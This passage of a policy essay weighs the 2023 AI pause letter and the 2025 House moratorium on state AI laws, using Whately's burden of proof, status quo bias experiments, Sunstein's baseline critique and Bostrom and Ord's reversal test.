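Whately's rule is of limited help in judging the two moratoria because it places a burden of proof on both sides. In 2023 laboratories were free to train what they liked, and in 2025 states were generally free to regulate AI. The Future of Life Institute and the House each proposed suspending an existing freedom, so each had to justify the change. But every new model and every new state law was also a change, so under the same rule OpenAI had to justify building a successor to GPT-4, and Colorado's legislators had to justify their law.

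Whately wanted people to apply the rule piece by piece. He complained that readers judged the Protestant Reformation as a whole, when the reformers had to justify only what they changed. By that standard, the Future of Life Institute did not have to defend leaving GPT-4 in use, but the House had to defend suspending Utah's disclosure law, regardless of its arguments against laws that no state had yet passed.

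Whately also wrote that somebody who wants to abolish a restriction can reply that "every Restriction is in itself an evil", so its defenders have to prove it necessary. This argument suits Adam Thierer, since the pause and Colorado's law would both have restricted companies. The House text was also a restriction, but on state governments, and Whately's example leaves open whether the argument applies to those.

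A defender of Utah's law could therefore cite the presumption for existing institutions, while Thierer cited the presumption against restrictions. Godden and Walton (2007) point out in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* that Whately offered only common sense for deciding which of two presumptions should prevail. They also find that he never properly explained why existing institutions deserve a presumption.

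In an 1884 objection that Godden and Walton recount, the philosopher Alfred Sidgwick held that such rules bind people only where an institution has the authority to set them. Congress has that authority over its own decisions. A bill that fails leaves the law as it was, so supporters of the state-law moratorium needed enough votes to pass it and did not get them. No institution had set a rule for the argument over the pause letter, and laboratories kept training AI models because nobody made them stop.

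### Experiments on status quo bias

People may also favour existing arrangements more than those arrangements deserve. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students at Boston University and Harvard a questionnaire about decisions facing individuals, managers and officials. In one question, students had to invest a hypothetical inheritance in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some read a version with no existing investment. Others read that much of the inheritance was already in one of the four, and that switching would cost almost nothing.

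When the money was already in municipal bonds, 47 per cent of students chose them, compared with 32 per cent in the neutral version and 21 per cent when the money was in something else. Some of these groups were small (19 students in the first), but 46 of the 66 options that Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested followed the same order. From the pooled results, they calculated that an option chosen by half of people in a neutral version would win by 59 per cent to 41 if it were the status quo.

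Another of their questions is closer to deciding how much AI training or state law to allow. Students played a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and nearby farmers. Each was told that the previous commissioner had given the town either 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet in an earlier drought. Their own allocations to the town averaged 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000, respectively. All the students had the same figures on how much water the town and the farmers needed, yet about a quarter of the difference between the old allocations carried over into the new ones. Some of this influence may have been reasonable, since a predecessor's choice can be a hint about what works.

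*Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the original questions with two online samples of just over 300 Americans each and found strong support for the bias in three.

This suggests that "this keeps things as they are" can persuade people more than it should, though it doesn't show that anybody was biased about AI. One likely cause is loss aversion, which *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) explains as people's tendency to give a loss more weight than a missed gain. Opponents of the House text could point to losses, such as the existing rights that Tom Kemp said Californians would lose, while Yann LeCun, arguing against the pause, could point only to benefits that people did not have yet. Loss aversion would therefore have made the House text look worse than it was and the pause look milder.

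### Existing arrangements as choices

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein denied that existing arrangements are neutral. His 1987 article "Lochner's Legacy" is about the period of *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. According to *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (Bernstein 2003), Sunstein thought the judges' main mistake was their choice of baseline, rather than the activism critics often accuse them of. In his view, they treated the market as part of nature and measured every regulation as a departure from it, although the market depended on rules of property and contract that courts had made.

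In *The Partial Constitution*, Sunstein (1993) made a similar complaint about constitutional law in general. He argued that when lawyers treat an unjust status quo as neutral, their reasoning produces injustice.

Bernstein argues that Sunstein got the history wrong, and that the judges did not regard the common law as natural or try to preserve the existing distribution of wealth. In *Reply*, Sunstein (2003) called Bernstein's article extremely valuable but incomplete. He also said that his own article "was not a work of legal history". The reasoning about baselines can be sound even if Bernstein is right about the judges.

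That reasoning undermines Ronald Bailey's description of trial and error as "the usual human path" when it is applied to the pause letter. A laboratory that trains a model without asking anyone still depends on courts to protect its ownership of its computers and trade secrets, and to decide who pays if the model hurts somebody. Leaving the law as it was would have been a choice about who bears the risk, just as a pause would have been.

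The lightly regulated internet that Thierer wanted to copy was a legal arrangement, and so was the states' power to regulate AI. Bailey, Thierer and the states' supporters each had to justify their preferred arrangement by its results or fairness.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed their test for disputes over whether to raise or lower some quantity. It has four steps:

1. Somebody believes that changing the quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall.
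2. Ask whether changing it in the other direction would also be bad.
3. If the answer is yes, that person has to explain why the present value is better than the values on either side of it.
4. If they cannot, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Many people think that safely raising everybody's intelligence would do more harm than good, and most of them would also oppose lowering it. People who hold both views are claiming that the present level is about right. Bostrom and Ord think this would be a surprising coincidence, because a quantity can take many values and only a few of them are better than the values just above and below.

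Intelligence stays roughly the same unless somebody intervenes. But the size of the largest training runs and the number of state AI laws were both growing, so keeping either at its present level required a halt. The test is therefore hardest to pass for people who wanted the growth to stop exactly where it was.

### The permitted scale of training

The Future of Life Institute opposed training anything more powerful than GPT-4, but it did not ask for a lower limit, such as the level of GPT-3. It had promised that the pause would affect very few companies, so it presumably thought a limit that low would do more harm than good. It therefore had to explain why GPT-4 was the right limit.

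The best reason for setting the pause letter's limit at GPT-4 was that it was the most powerful model people had tried. A lower limit would have stopped rivals from training models similar to those people had already used, while a higher one would have allowed models more powerful than any they had used. This is a good reason to set a limit at the frontier, wherever that is. But GPT-4 had been public for only eight days when the letter appeared. People had used the model behind the first version of ChatGPT for nearly four months, so a limit based on experience might have been better set there.

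Bostrom and Ord accept that risk can justify keeping the status quo, but only if the expected losses from change exceed the expected gains, including gains nobody has thought of. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or most of the technology that followed. Max Tegmark left such gains out of his estimate of what existing AI could deliver. The pause was therefore justified only if the possible losses were very large. Losing human control over AI would be a large enough loss, so the institute can meet Bostrom and Ord's condition if that loss was likely enough.

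Bostrom and Ord also propose a *double reversal test*, which begins with an outside event. Suppose an earthquake had damaged the factories that make advanced chips, and governments had built new ones so that laboratories could still train models of GPT-4's size. Once the damaged factories reopened, there would be enough chips for larger models. Anyone who would let laboratories use all the chips has no good reason to oppose larger training runs without an earthquake. The Future of Life Institute would presumably have wanted to keep the limit, because it worried about what the models could do, however the chips became available.

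The pause's opponents favoured the existing law, which set no limit. Since there was no limit to raise, the test has to apply to the pace of development. LeCun, Andrew Ng and Bailey opposed slowing the laboratories down, so the question is whether they would also have opposed a government programme to speed them up. LeCun might have welcomed one, because he thought better systems would help a great many people. In that case, he would not have had to defend the existing pace.

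Bailey, writing for a libertarian magazine, would probably have opposed such a programme. He could argue that companies learn best from their mistakes when they choose their own pace. But if they set that pace out of fear of rivals, as Sundar Pichai's remarks suggested, they may move too fast to learn as well as they could.

### The amount of state AI law

In May 2025 hardly anyone thought that states had exactly the right amount of AI law. Supporters of the House text wanted less of it, so they did not have to show that the existing amount was best. They pass the test because they wanted a change, so they cannot also claim to be preserving the laws as they stood.

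A halt on new laws only, as Thierer first proposed, is harder to justify. It would have left Utah's disclosure law in force and stopped other states from copying it. If the law did more harm than good, Utah should have repealed it, and if it did more good, other states should have been free to adopt it. Thierer did not claim that the existing amount of regulation was best, and he later endorsed the House text. Someone who wanted to keep the existing laws but block new ones would need another reason, such as the plans people had already made around the laws in force.

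Most of the moratorium's prominent opponents, such as Maria Cantwell, Gary Marcus and Phil Weiser, also pass the test, because they wanted more laws from the states, Congress or both.

The test works less well for state law than for training. It requires a quantity that can go up or down, and "the amount of state AI law" covers both Utah's disclosure rule and bills like SB 1047. A legislator can sensibly want more laws of one kind and fewer of another. The test is also less decisive for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord concede, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a good stopping point. Suspending most state AI laws for ten years would have been a large change, so a person could oppose both that and a huge expansion of state law without being biased. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought.

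### Good reasons to leave things alone

Transition costs, reliance, irreversibility and the value of waiting can all justify keeping an existing arrangement, even if a better one is possible. They can also justify changing course if events are already moving towards something that would be hard to undo.

| Reason | Pause letter | House text |
|---|---|---|
| **Transition costs** | Mixed | Mostly against, for laws in force |
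| **Reliance** | Weakly against | Against, for laws in force |
| **Irreversibility** | For, if people could lose control of AI | Weakly for |
| **Value of waiting** | For, if six months would have taught people enough | For laws on the most powerful models, against for most others |

Transition costs are the one-off costs of moving to a new arrangement. Bostrom and Ord's example is the metric system, which the United States might sensibly decline to adopt even though it is better. They think people easily exaggerate such costs, because the benefits of a good change last. With AI, though, the costs recur, because schools and employers that have adapted to one model soon have to adapt to the next. This is a point in favour of a pause.

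A temporary halt requires two transitions. The pause would have required laboratories to move staff and computers to other work and then, perhaps six months later, move them back. The ban would have required states to restart enforcement after ten years, probably with officials who had never done it. Suspending Utah's law would have saved little for companies that had already paid to comply with it. Colorado's law had not taken effect, so companies could still have avoided much of its cost. Transition costs are therefore a stronger reason to stop laws that have not taken effect than to suspend laws that have.

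The argument from reliance is that people have made plans around the existing rules, and it is unfair to upset those plans without good cause. Consumers in Utah had come to expect certain businesses to tell them when they were dealing with generative AI, but nobody yet depended on the protections in Colorado's law.

The pause proposed in 2023 would have disrupted mostly the plans of the laboratories and their investors. But OpenAI had raised the possibility of slower growth before the pause letter, so its investors had some warning.

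Irreversibility was central to the argument for the pause. *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025), a National Law Review commentary published a week after the Senate vote, makes the best case for applying that concern to state laws. It argues that a new law soon becomes the status quo and is "very hard to amend or remove" once special interests defend it and legislators have their reputations to protect. Early rules might also tie companies to the kind of AI that existed when legislators wrote them.

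That is a real danger, but states had already vetoed, delayed or weakened several AI measures without a moratorium. A moratorium is also a law, and Congress had made its temporary halt on internet taxes permanent. If laws are hard to remove, that is a reason to be careful with both regulations and moratoria, and to give both an end date.

Waiting makes sense when a mistake would be hard to undo and people would learn something from the delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a step has an 80 per cent chance of a gain of 10 and a 20 per cent chance of a permanent loss of 30. Taking it now is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average. If waiting reduces the value by 1 but reveals which outcome is coming, people can take the step only when it is safe, so waiting is worth 8 − 1 = 7. If waiting reveals nothing, it is worth only 2 − 1 = 1, and they should go ahead. They should also go ahead if they could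 undo enough of the damage to cut the loss to 2, because acting at once would then be worth 8 − 0.4 = 7.6, more than the 7 from waiting.

Supporters of both moratoria argued that too little was known about AI, but that supports a halt only if people would learn more during it. In a six-month pause, people would have learned how GPT-4 was being used and misused. They would have learned less about more powerful models, which researchers can't fully study until someone builds them. The case for the pause was strong on irreversibility but weaker on how much people would have learned.

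Halting state AI laws might have made it harder to learn how to regulate AI. *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Lichfield, 2025) argues that states should be free to regulate how people use AI, because Congress would learn what works from 50 experiments at once. Even badly drafted laws would produce useful evidence. Under the House text, people could still have learned how well general laws work when applied to AI, but very little about how AI-specific laws work.

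To show that regulation can backfire, the National Law Review commentary cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that a surge in liability risk for polymer suppliers badly damaged innovation in medical implants. The study also supports Lichfield's point, since economists could measure that effect only because the risk had changed.

State experiments work less well for rules on how a laboratory builds its most powerful models. Such rules affect users everywhere, so other states have no separate version to compare. Lichfield accepted a moratorium on such state laws, and that moratorium is easier to defend than the one the House passed.
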